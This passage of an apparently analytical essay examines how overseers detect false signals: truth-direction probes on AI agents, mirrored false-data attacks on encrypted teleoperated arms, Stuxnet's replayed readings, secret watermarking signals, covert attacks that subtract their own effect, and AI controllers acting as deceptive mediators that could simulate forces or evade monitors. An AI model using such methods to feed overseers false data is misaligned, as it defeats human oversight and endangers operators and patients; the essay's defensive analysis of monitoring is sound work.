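The last row comes from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). A score near zero means the probe consistently called true statements false and false ones true. Probes on the model's middle layers didn't have this problem, but finding that out required testing negated statements with known answers. Xu and colleagues' probe recovered to 0.84 on web research after training on a few dozen labelled examples of the new task, so a little more outside evidence can help a lot.

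How well a probe carries over to other settings also depends on what it has learned to track. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their probe tracks whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised. They tested it on agents that had read malicious instructions planted by an outsider and signed in the user's name. It flagged only 7% to 9% of the resulting actions, about the same as its false-alarm rate, because the agents took the instructions to be genuine. After recalibration on 29 tasks, it flagged 88% to 89%. Without recalibration, such a detector may catch a knowing lie but miss an outsider's interference or an honest mistake. Fayyazi and colleagues also prove that if an agent hasn't yet seen the fact that makes an action forbidden, no monitor of its text or internal activity can do better than chance at telling whether the action is forbidden.

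They also did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe, though they cite studies in which models learned to evade such monitors. An overseer would most want a check calibrated on easy cases to carry over to deliberate deception, but a deceptive system could behave differently on those easy cases.

An overseer could keep testing a detector by investigating a random sample of real reports. To be 95% confident that the detector misses no more than 10% of false reports, the overseer would need to find at least 29 false reports and confirm that the detector caught them all. A detector that missed 10% would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 0.05. If 5% of reports are false, finding 29 would mean investigating about 580. That is far less work than checking every report, but the overseer would have to repeat it whenever the developer retrained the model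 or gave it a new kind of job.

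## Whether a remote operator can detect false motion and force from the link alone

Someone steering a distant robot arm by feel has to act on each signal as it arrives, whereas the overseer of an AI agent can investigate a sample of its reports afterwards. The operator may also have nothing to compare a signal with except other signals on the same link. They can still detect a false signal if it doesn't fit the others, so their chances depend on the physics of the arm and on how well the attacker understands it.

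### Two arms joined by software

In two-way remote handling with force feedback, engineers call the operator's handle the leader arm and the distant arm that copies it the follower. Takanashi, Kosugi and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber-Secure Teleoperation With Encrypted Four-Channel Bilateral Control*, describe a system in which each arm sends the other both its joint angles and the outside forces acting on it. The controllers try to maintain two conditions:

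θ_leader − θ_follower = 0

τ_leader + τ_follower = 0

Here θ is a joint's angle, and τ is the torque (turning force) that the operator applies to the leader or the surroundings apply to the follower. When both conditions hold, the arms behave as if a rigid rod joined them. In tests, the follower pressed against a sponge and then a piece of aluminium, so that the operator could feel the difference in hardness.

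Even when nobody has falsified the force feedback, it is partly an estimate, because the arms in this system have no force sensors. Software estimates the total load on each motor from its current and speed, subtracts the predicted effects of gravity, friction and cable tension, and treats the remainder as contact force. If wear made a joint stiffer, the operator might therefore feel faint resistance when the arm was touching nothing.

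### Delay leaves little time to check

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) delayed the commands sent to the Raven II, a surgical research robot. Three people each used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard.

| Delay added to commands | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 33 s | 65 s |
| About 100 ms | 100 s | 100 s | 137 s |
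| 400 to 600 ms | 248 s | 620 s | 261 s |
| 300 to 700 ms | 632 s | 745 s | 229 s |

The last two delays have the same average, but two of the three people took much longer when the delay varied more. An unpredictable delay may therefore be worse than a steady one, though three people are too few to be sure.

In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) writes that delay substantially hinders operators once it reaches 200 milliseconds and makes precise handling unfeasible above 500. A delay of only 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step while climbing stairs.

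Given these figures, an operator can't pause to verify each signal. The operator responds to a force by moving, and the movement changes the next force. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) calculate that the Raven's main joints complete 90% of a commanded jump within 9 to 26 milliseconds, roughly a hundred times faster than a person can correct it. Operators can stop occasionally to run a check, but while working they mostly have to trust what they feel.

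### A mirror image that fits the equations

Some false signals would pass any check of the link's own data. Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, prove this for an arm with two joints. One turns the arm left and right about a vertical axis, and the other tilts it up and down. Its motion follows two equations:

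(m l² cos²θ₂ + J) θ̈₁ − 2 m l² cosθ₂ sinθ₂ θ̇₁ θ̇₂ = τ₁

m l² θ̈₂ + m l² cosθ₂ sinθ₂ θ̇₁² + m g l cosθ₂ = τ₂

θ₁ is the turn and θ₂ the tilt above horizontal. One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. τ₁ and τ₂ are the motor torques, m is the mass of the handle, l is its distance from the tilting joint, J is the base's resistance to turning, and g is the strength of gravity.

Mirroring the turn replaces θ₁ with −θ₁ and τ₁ with −τ₁. Every term in the first equation contains exactly one factor that changes sign, so both sides change sign and the equation still holds. In the second equation, the turn appears only as θ̇₁², and squaring removes the minus sign. The same arm could therefore have produced the mirrored record of motion. This holds for any starting angle of the turn, because the equations contain the turn's speed and acceleration but not its angle.

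Suppose something on the link mirrors turns in both directions. When the operator turns the leader 10 degrees to the right, the follower receives an order to turn 10 degrees to the left, and its reply is mirrored too, so it reaches the operator as a turn to the right.

| | At the follower | What reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 10 degrees to the left | 10 degrees to the right |
| Contact | An obstacle on the left pushes back to the right | An obstacle on the right pushes back to the left |

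The leader's controller finds no difference between the two arms' angles, so it applies no correcting force. If the follower hits something, the operator feels an obstacle in the direction they are moving, as they would expect.

The same trick fails for the tilt because of gravity. Mirroring θ₂ and τ₂ changes the sign of every term in the second equation except m g l cosθ₂, since an angle and its negative have the same cosine. This leaves a mismatch of 2 m g l cosθ₂. For example, an arm held still at 30 degrees above horizontal needs an upward torque of about 0.87 m g l. The mirrored record would show a motionless arm 30 degrees below horizontal, with its motor applying the same torque downwards. A real arm held there would also need an upward torque, so a monitor given the arm's weight could reject the record. But Kwon and colleagues point out that this check fails if each arm's controller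 cancels the arm's weight locally, because the link then carries only the remaining torque.

Enlarging the motion also fails. If the link doubled the turn and its torque, the first equation would still balance, but the θ̇₁² term in the second would quadruple. Only a multiplier of 1 or −1 leaves that term unchanged, because the multiplier is squared.

### What the Atlanta–Tokyo experiment measured

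Kwon and colleagues put the leader in Atlanta and the follower in Tokyo. A person moved the leader in a wave-like pattern, first tilting it and then turning it. In some trials a metal block obstructed the follower.

With normal signals, the follower tracked the leader closely. When the block was in the way, the follower stopped after about 5 degrees of turn and 3 degrees of tilt, the estimated contact torques rose on both arms, and the leader's movement leveled off as the person felt the resistance. With mirrored signals, the follower turned the opposite way and the contact force also reversed. In a further trial, an attempt to double the follower's motion produced highly abnormal readings that revealed the interference.

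The experiment shows that a mirrored link can run on real arms and carry contact forces. But the researchers didn't measure whether the operator noticed. They also couldn't check that the mirrored and normal traces were identical, because no one moves a handle exactly the same way twice. The claim that the interference is undetectable therefore depends on the algebra.

The researchers also altered the signals within their own control software, whereas an outsider would have to start altering signals in both directions at the same moment and cope with real delays. The size of those delays is unclear, because the paper gives a latency below 10 milliseconds between cities about 11,000 kilometres apart, a distance light would need about 37 milliseconds to cover.

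### Why encryption did not protect the signals

The arms exchanged encrypted signals throughout. Takanashi and colleagues designed the encryption to hide both the data and the controller's settings. They used ElGamal, a scheme that lets a computer multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The controller can then calculate commands without holding the secret key, so someone who broke into it would learn little.

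The same property also lets anyone on the line multiply the numbers. An outsider who can't read an encrypted joint angle can still turn it into a valid encryption of that angle times another number. Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable. If the arm starts from zero, mirroring requires only multiplying by −1. Takanashi and colleagues had expected encrypted control to make falsified signals easier to detect. It made them easier to detect in the doubling trial, because halving an encrypted odd number produced nonsense, but not in the mirrored trial.

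This encryption provided confidentiality without integrity, the reverse of what the seismic stations designed for the Soviet Union offered. A message authentication code on each packet would let the receiving arm reject a mirrored angle. The added delay seems tolerable, since Bonaci and colleagues found they could add existing security measures to the Raven without significantly affecting its performance. But according to Sabouri, a Spanish cybersecurity agency disclosed in October 2025 that the control channel of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that US and allied forces use for patrols, had neither encryption nor authentication.

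As with any signed sensor data, the code would still certify a reading that someone had already altered inside the robot.

### How well statistical tests work

Where a false signal doesn't fit the physics exactly, a monitor may be able to detect it. The standard method predicts each measurement from the commands and a model of the machine, then looks at the residual, which is the measurement minus the prediction. The chi-squared test combines the residuals into one number:

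g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

where r is the list of residuals and S describes how much they normally vary together. For a single signal, g is just the square of the residual divided by its usual spread. The monitor raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more false signals and also produces more false alarms.

Sabouri states that such tests detect only 35% to 75% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate "in typical robotic environments". The survey cites a 2020 book chapter for this range, *Penetration testing ROS*, which is about probing the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework, for security holes. That is an odd source for the performance of a statistical detector, and the survey names no robot or experiment behind the numbers, so they deserve little weight.

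A detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the false signal. For one signal with normally distributed noise and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test catches 35% of false readings if the offset is about 1.6 times the noise's standard deviation, and 75% if it is about 2.6 times. Mirrored signals leave the residual as it would be in normal operation, so the test would flag 5% of them, the same rate as for genuine signals.

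Figures with a clearer origin are no more encouraging. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares its own method with a CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time. The CUSUM test appears to have detected 30%, 48% and 39% of attacks in three comparisons, with false-alarm rates of about 2.5% to 2.8%. The new method did better. None of the comparisons involved a person steering a robot, so the numbers may not apply to remote operators.

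Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for continuous use. Zhang and colleagues consider a monitor that checks a surgical robot's data every 227 milliseconds, or 15,850 times an hour. At 5%, it would raise about 790 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.006%, and the monitor would then miss many more real problems. Stopping after each alarm isn't always safe either, because a four-legged robot that shuts down in mid-stride may fall.

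Someone who knows the threshold can also keep every deviation below it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculates how far these "zero-alarm attacks" can push a system off course without triggering chi-squared and CUSUM tests.

### Experiments on a surgical robot

Bonaci and colleagues worked with 20 engineering students on the Raven surgical robot. They distinguish interference with the surgeon's commands from interference with the video and touch feedback. They argue that altered commands are fairly easy to notice because the robot moves oddly. When they shuffled the order of the commands, the arms jerked and participants noticed immediately. Altered feedback is harder to produce, because the robot sends so much data, but also harder to detect. The robot carries out the surgeon's genuine commands, but the surgeon may harm the patient by responding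 sensibly to false feedback.

Zhang and colleagues tested how small a false movement a monitor could detect. They added false values to one joint's data in public recordings of a real Raven and checked whether software could tell the altered stretches from the originals. The smallest detectable change depended heavily on how quickly it was introduced. Their neural network could detect a sudden jump of 0.019 degrees, which corresponds to an error at the instrument's tip well below the 1 millimetre they take as the clinical limit. When the change built up evenly over the 227-millisecond window, the smallest detectable amount was 0.174 degrees.

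That second figure corresponds to 0.77 degrees a second. A slower drift stays below the limit in every window, however far it goes, and at just under that speed it would reach 10 degrees in about 13 seconds. A CUSUM test might catch such a drift by adding up the evidence across windows, but it would also have to tolerate natural drift. In one recording, with the robot carrying a 500-gram load, a joint's reported angle drifted 0.8 degrees from its true value over six hours, probably because the drive cables stretched, and the network did not detect it.

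To detect slow changes, the researchers added a sensor outside the robot's measuring system. They compared the joint's error, as measured by that sensor, with the gap between two other motors whose cables share a path. Cable stretch changes both the error and the gap, whereas a falsified angle changes only the error. They tested the method on one joint. A well-informed attacker could also falsify the other motors' readings.

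An earlier detector for surgical robots predicts what each command will do before it reaches the motors. Sabouri credits it with 90% accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of method can't detect changes to data on its way back from the robot.

### When the controller itself produces the forces

An AI controller that both moves the follower and computes the forces on the operator's handle would be much better able to interfere than the outsider considered so far.

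If the controller itself sent false data, authentication would not help, because the controller is the legitimate sender. Nor would it have to rely on symmetry. With a good model of the arm, it could simulate a whole movement, including the pull of gravity that gives away a mirrored tilt, and send the operator the simulated angles and forces while the real arm did something else. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive monitoring can fail against adversaries who know the system's model and have access to its inputs and outputs. Unlike an outsider, a controller would not have to acquire that knowledge and access, because it needs both to do its job.

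On a link that only relays forces, a force with no visible cause suggests a fault. The operator loses this warning sign if the controller routinely adds guiding forces, because an unexplained push to the left may then be helpful guidance, a modelling error or a deception, and it feels the same in each case.

Deception is not the most likely of these. A controller with an outdated friction model will produce false contact forces by mistake. If developers trained a controller on operators' ratings of how natural the handle felt, it could learn to smooth out the jolt of a real collision, because operators would rate the smoother version higher. No experiment described here has tested this, but it would follow the pattern Lang and colleagues found for written reports.

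A safety filter can limit the damage. Sabouri describes filters that replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one, using a mathematical description of the positions the robot is allowed to occupy. But the filter needs the robot's actual position. It will keep a mirrored arm away from a patient on the left if it reads the follower's joints directly, but if it relies on mirrored angles, it will protect an empty space on the right instead.

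A false signal is more dangerous when a surgical robot is autonomous. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a robot acts directly on its own data, with no surgeon watching who might catch what the monitor misses.

### What a camera or a lopsided arm would reveal

A camera on the wall in Tokyo would have exposed the mirrored motion by showing the follower turning left while the operator turned the handle right. Kwon and colleagues' result depends on the operator having no such view. They note that the usual definition of a perfectly undetectable attack assumes a detector that receives true measurements, and that their own definition does not.

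The video has to travel by a route that the interference can't reach. If it shares the link, someone could flip it left to right so that the follower appears to turn the correct way. Lettering on the wall would then read backwards, but that helps only if the room contains lettering and the operator looks at it. A camera also can't measure force. It can show that the gripper is touching a pipe, but not whether it is pressing with 5 newtons or 50, so checking force requires a separate gauge at the remote site.

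A simpler defence against mirroring is to make the follower deliberately asymmetric, for example with a spring that always pulls it to the right with torque c. The first equation then gains a constant term that doesn't change sign in the mirror, so a mirrored record is wrong by 2c at every moment, much as a mirrored tilt is wrong because of gravity. This constant error is easy to detect. Even if 2c were half the usual spread of the measurements, about 120 independent readings would reveal it 95% of the time, with a false alarm in one test in 15,850. At the Atlanta–Tokyo system's rate of one reading every 20 milliseconds, that takes 2.4 seconds, or longer if neighbouring readings are correlated.

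Real arms are probably a little lopsided already. Takanashi and colleagues' model of friction and cable tension in the turning joint includes constant terms, which Kwon and colleagues' simpler equations leave out. But the controllers estimate these effects and subtract them before sending the contact force, so the clue may never reach the other end of the link. A spring would work only if the engineers left its pull in the transmitted signal.

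An operator could also use the surroundings to check for mirroring. If there is a fixed post 15 degrees to the right of the follower's resting position and nothing on the left, an operator who turns the handle right should feel contact at 15 degrees. On a mirrored link, the handle would keep moving because the follower would be turning left. This test takes a few seconds and needs no new equipment beyond the post.

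A controller with its own sensors and a good model could evade detection by both the spring and the post. It could calculate the spring's pull, and it could report contact with the post accurately, then falsify contact with a pipe a minute later. To catch that, a camera or gauge would have to observe the work itself at times the controller couldn't predict.

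## Control-room dashboards and what an independent sensor adds

A control room usually has many gauges, so an operator who doubts one reading can compare it with others. Whether that helps depends on what each gauge measures and how its reading reaches the screen. Operators saw reassuring displays during both an accident in 1979 and a sabotage campaign some 30 years later, for very different reasons.

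### A light that followed the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators believed it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the light responded to the command sent to the valve, not to the valve's position.

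The operators had other evidence of the leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, falling pressure in the cooling system, and rising radiation and a filling sump in the containment building around the reactor. But about two hours and 22 minutes passed before they stopped the leak by closing a second valve further down the pipe.

The control room made it hard to put the evidence together. According to the Commission, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that listed alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Investigators got their best record from a separate data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed. Regulators did not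 require plants to have one.

### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fragile cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two attacks from the code. How much damage they did is unclear.

The version of the earlier attack that someone submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007 tried to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It took over industrial controllers, computers that each ran the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. The malicious code placed itself between the sensors and the legitimate control program, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and replayed them to the program in a loop. The control-room screens and automatic alarms therefore also received normal readings while the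 code closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave.

Separate pressure controllers should then have opened exhaust valves. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that the attackers changed the controllers' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal.

The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It suspended the legitimate program and did not replay anything, although many accounts say it did. The controller's memory kept the last speeds the program had stored, so any screen that read them would have shown a constant value. That would have looked right, because centrifuge speed is normally constant. Meanwhile, the attack pushed the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard 164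 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection, which would have given them a check that did not depend on the controller.

### Safeguards against each failure

The misleading light was a design error, whereas the people behind Stuxnet meant to deceive, and the same safeguards would not have worked equally well against both.

| Safeguard | Stuck valve at Three Mile Island | Stuxnet's pressure attack |
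|---|---|---|
| Position sensor on each valve, connected to the main controller | Would have shown the valve open | The code could have replayed this reading too |
| Comparing the readings already on display | The hot pipe contradicted the light | The replayed readings came from the same 21 seconds, so they agreed |
| Data authentication | No use, because the light's signal was genuine | Could expose old values, but not a wrongly calibrated sensor |
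| Pressure gauge with its own wiring and display | The falling pressure was already available | Would have shown the pressure rising |

Authentication would have detected the replay only if each sensor had numbered and signed its readings and a computer outside the controller had checked them. A program that looked for exact repetition would probably also have caught the loop, since real readings contain noise. Attackers could defeat that check by adding a little noise to the loop.

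### When another monitor adds information

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal test for when a new source helps. The paper is about evaluating AI systems, but the argument applies to any set of instruments. Write o_i(s) for the reading that monitor i gives in situation s. A new monitor lets the overseer distinguish more only if there are two situations, s and s′, such that

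o_i(s) = o_i(s′) for every existing monitor i, but o_new(s) ≠ o_new(s′)

Mahran writes, "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." To add information, an independent sensor must distinguish two situations that look the same on all the existing monitors.

A simplified version of the valve at Three Mile Island shows how this works:

| Situation | Command light | Second light on the same wire | Drain pipe |
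|---|---|---|---|
| Command to open, valve open | "Open" | "Open" | Hot |
| Command to close, valve closed | "Closed" | "Closed" | Cool |
| Command to close, valve stuck open | "Closed" | "Closed" | Hot |

The second light only gives some protection against a failed bulb. The pipe's temperature is much more useful because it differs between the two situations in which the light reads "closed".

Mahran also works out what a mediator can hide if it controls one channel, j, and can make it show anything. It can pass off s as s′ exactly when

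o_i(s) = o_i(s′) for every other channel i, and o_j(s) ≠ o_j(s′)

Suppose a mediator controls the command light but not the thermometer on the pipe. If the valve is stuck open, the mediator could switch the light to "open" and hide the order to close it, but it could not make the valve appear closed, because the thermometer would still show a hot pipe. If it controlled the thermometer instead, it could hide the stuck valve by reporting a cool pipe, since the light already reads "closed".

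The result depends on two conditions. First, the overseer must compare the readings and reject combinations that no real situation would produce, which the operators in 1979 failed to do. Second, the other channels must stay accurate whatever the mediator does. Stuxnet's pressure attack violated the second condition because all the relevant readings in the control room passed through the infected controller.

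### Misses with a shared cause

Mahran's test treats readings as exact, but real sensors sometimes miss faults. If two sensors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But the sensors often share a power supply, a cable, software or a technician who calibrates both the same way, so their misses may not be independent.

Reliability engineers commonly model this with a number β, the share of each sensor's misses that come from a cause affecting both. If each sensor misses a share p of faults, then approximately

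P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p = 10% and β = 10%, the chance of missing a fault altogether is 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or about 1.8%. This is nearly double the 1% it would be if none of the misses had a common cause.

Adding more sensors of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Number of sensors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
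|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The last column never falls below 1%, however many copies the plant buys. A different kind of sensor can do better even if it is individually worse. If it misses 15% of faults but shares no causes with the first sensor, the chance that both miss a fault falls to 1.5% (0.1 × 0.15). Adding it to two matching sensors would bring the chance that all three miss to about 0.3%. An extra sensor also means more false alarms. If each of two sensors raises a false alarm in 1% of checks and operators respond to either, they will respond unnecessarily in about 2% of checks.

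β is hard to measure from experience. An overseer would need to observe well over a thousand faults to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1.8% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence, and few plants have that many. Engineers therefore have to estimate β largely from the design, by tracing what the sensors have in common.

Deliberate interference makes a shared weakness more dangerous than the formula implies. At Natanz, the sensors on the exhaust valves and on the main gas lines used the same products and logic, so the same trick would work on all of them, as Langner notes. The attackers could trigger this weakness whenever they liked, whereas the formula treats it as causing a tenth of misses at random.

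### A secret test signal

In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed readings without adding a sensor. They compare the problem to intruders playing back old footage on a security camera. In their method, the overseer makes small random changes to the plant's commands and keeps them secret. Real readings will contain the plant's faint response to those changes, while a recording will contain its response to earlier ones. Weerakkody and colleagues liken the changes to a nonce, a random number that a security protocol uses once to prove that a reply is not a replay of an old one.

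Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, set out the mathematics. At step k, the plant receives the command

u_k = u*_k + Δu_k

where u* is what the controller would normally send and Δu is the secret random change. The detector is the chi-squared test again, this time adding up the prediction errors over the last T steps:

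g_k = Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)ᵀ P⁻¹ (y_i − ŷ_i)

Here y_i is the set of readings at step i, ŷ_i is the prediction, and P describes how the errors normally vary. With m sensors and no attack, g averages mT.

Without the secret signal, g would settle at the same average during a replay in many stable plants. The detector's predictions use the incoming readings, so they soon fall into line with the recording. With the signal, the average during a replay eventually rises to

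mT + 2T × trace(CᵀP⁻¹CV)

where C relates the plant's state to its readings, V describes how much the secret signal makes the predicted state vary, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor of 2 arises because the recording contains the response to old changes while the predictions contain the response to new ones, and both add to the mismatch.

With one sensor and a window of ten readings, g averages 18 during a replay and 10 otherwise if the signal's effect on the predictions has 40% of the variance of normal errors. A threshold of 18.3 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If we treat the readings as independent, a single window would catch the replay about 40% of the time at that threshold. Doubling the signal's power raises the replay average to 26 and the chance of detection to about 70%.

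The random changes also make the plant run less well. If J is the controller's average cost, which combines deviations from the target with the effort of correcting them, the new cost is

J′ = J + trace(MQ)

where Q describes the size of the secret signal and M depends on the plant and on the controller's priorities. Doubling the signal's power therefore doubles the extra cost. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 30% increase in control cost to expose a replay at a 5% false-alarm rate.

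The idea can also work with cameras. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a moving human arm. A simulated attacker replaced the robot's live camera images with old ones.

| | Without the secret signal | With the secret signal |
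|---|---|---|
| Replays caught | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Detection took a median of 1.23 seconds. When Parameshwaran and colleagues had the robot stop after a confident detection of an attack, the number of replay runs in which it came within 3 centimetres of the human arm fell from 20 out of 30 to none. But the method also falsely flagged a fifth of normal runs, which would be hard to tolerate in a factory.

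Adding a secret signal to the control commands could probably have exposed Stuxnet's loop of recorded sensor readings, because the recording would not have responded to the signal. The valve indicator light at Three Mile Island would have passed the same test, because it followed the commands sent to the valve whether or not the valve moved. An overseer there would have had to look for the response in the pressure or the pipe temperature.

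### A mediator that subtracts its own effect

Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the adversary can't observe the secret signal. This assumption is doubtful when the mediator is the controller itself, because the controller usually passes commands to the pumps and valves. If it can see the signal's random changes and has a good model of the plant, it can calculate the expected response and report that.

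It may not even need to see them. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a covert attack, in which an adversary controls both the commands to the plant and the readings from it. In a linear plant, where the effects of different inputs simply add up, let u be the overseer's command, including the secret part, and let a be the adversary's addition. If G converts commands into readings, then

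true reading = G(u + a) + noise

reported reading = true reading − Ga = Gu + noise

For example, the overseer's random change might raise the water in a tank by 2 millimetres while the adversary's extra inflow raises it by 300. The adversary subtracts 300 from the true rise of 302 and reports the remaining 2, which matches what the overseer expects because it is the plant's real response to the random change.

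This works only with a good model of the plant. If the adversary's estimate of its own effect is off by 5%, the report will be wrong by 15 millimetres, which a detector may notice. To keep the error below 1 millimetre, the adversary could move the water by no more than 20 millimetres. An AI controller that learns from years of plant data could probably reduce that 5% error, so this protection may weaken over time.

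*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a more robust signal against adversaries who can read and alter some of the live channels. Weerakkody and colleagues go further and attach an extra system to the plant, which has its own sensors and keeps changing its behaviour according to a secret sequence. The plant's true state influences the extra system, so an adversary has to fake the readings from both. In their tank simulation, an adversary who knew the sequence could change the water levels considerably without detection, while one who had to guess it was detected even when the disturbances were small. The defence works only as long as the overseer keeps the sequence, and the equipment that uses it, out of the controller's reach.

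### Separate safety systems

Engineers can also make some protection independent of what operators believe by adding a safety system with its own sensors and logic. The system acts directly, for example by closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit, so it can work even if every screen in the control room is wrong.

Stuxnet's pressure attack ran inside the protection system at Natanz. The system could isolate failing centrifuges and release excess gas, so whoever controlled it could use its valves to raise the pressure. Langner points out that protection systems often run on the same hardware as ordinary controllers. Safety systems add features such as backup components and code checks, but these are not designed to withstand an attack.

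The speed attack did not interfere with the protection system, so the system could still isolate centrifuges that broke. The system's screen marked each isolated centrifuge with a grey dot, and operators were used to grey dots because the centrifuges had always been unreliable. The display was accurate, but operators could not tell from it whether centrifuges were failing because of sabotage or their usual unreliability.

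At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Their training had emphasised the danger of overfilling the pressuriser, the tank with the stuck valve on top, and its level was rising. The Commission concluded that the reactor core would not have suffered damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

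Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had made a similar mistake in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

A safety system that nobody can override would have prevented the damage in 1979, but it would also leave operators unable to intervene when its own sensors fail. A reasonable compromise is to allow an override only when a reading from outside the disputed display supports it. A direct measurement of the water in the reactor would have provided such a reading, but according to BTW Media, the instruments did not directly show how much coolant there was.

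### AI that reads the same instruments

Many plants already use AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, describes typical and potential uses. Some modern controllers run small models that spot anomalies or help to maintain a known safe state. Other models analyse the data behind the operators' displays, warn of early signs of equipment trouble or recommend actions. Companies typically use language models on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant, so using one to summarise plant status for operators would go beyond the typical practice CISA describes.

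Mahran's test suggests that such tools can identify distinctions people have overlooked. But a model that reads only the data already on the dashboard cannot tell apart situations that produce the same data, however capable it is. Given the readings from Three Mile Island, a good model should have detected that a hot drain pipe was inconsistent with a closed valve. If it had been given Stuxnet's replayed readings, it would have reported that all was well, which might have made operators more confident.

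A model that filters alarms also mediates what operators perceive. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that operators who rely on AI too heavily may miss critical safety information that the AI misses. They may also lose the skill to run equipment without it. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* quotes Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace, who reads the guidance as urging caution about relying on language models first for safety decisions, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain.

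The flood of alarms in 1979 is still a good argument for filtering, and a reviewer could check a random sample of the suppressed alarms. But if one in a thousand of those were suppressed wrongly, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. For the few alarms that matter most, it would be safer to run a separate wire that bypasses the filter and connects the sensor directly to a panel.

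## Whether people notice false content in augmented reality

Someone wearing an augmented-reality headset seems better placed than a control-room operator to notice false content, because they are standing in the scene that the software annotates and may see that a wrong label or arrow doesn't fit. Whether this can replace technical safeguards depends on how the headset lets them see the scene and how well people spot things that don't belong.

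### Seeing through glass and seeing through cameras

Some headsets have transparent displays that add graphics to the light arriving from the room. *Transparency and Scission in Augmented Reality* compares the effect to reflections in a window. The room shows through the graphics and distorts their colour and contrast. Such a display can distract the wearer from a real object but cannot easily hide it. If the power fails, the wearer still sees the room.

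Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 instead film the room with cameras and show the video on screens in front of the eyes. *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness* (El Chemaly, Khattar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cameras sit in a slightly different place from the eyes, so unprocessed video makes objects appear in the wrong position and exaggerates their movement. Software can correct this by redrawing the scene. A headset of this type therefore alters what the wearer sees even when it isn't set up to deceive, and one that is could remove, replace or delay anything in view.

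People also look around less when they see through a headset's cameras. *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026) tracked the eyes and bodies of people assembling blocks in these headsets. Their peripheral vision narrowed, and they made shorter eye movements and fewer large head movements. Moving the head is one way to catch a virtual object that doesn't quite stay in place, so people wearing these headsets may make this check less often.

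The headset's maker decides how much control to give apps, but apps can sometimes get around the limits. The Quest 3 doesn't let apps alter its built-in view of the room. *ShadAR* (2026), a system that changes the wearer's view on request, turns the built-in view off and draws its own from one of the headset's cameras, which gives the app control of the whole picture. Meta gives apps only one camera at a time, so the replacement is flat, and an attentive wearer might notice the change.

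### Four kinds of false content

In the most detailed test so far, *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) told 26 people aged 20 to 38 that they were evaluating helper apps on the Vision Pro. Each of the four apps gave real help with a task and also showed something false, as if an attacker had taken it over. The apps used only standard drawing functions and didn't need access to the camera images.

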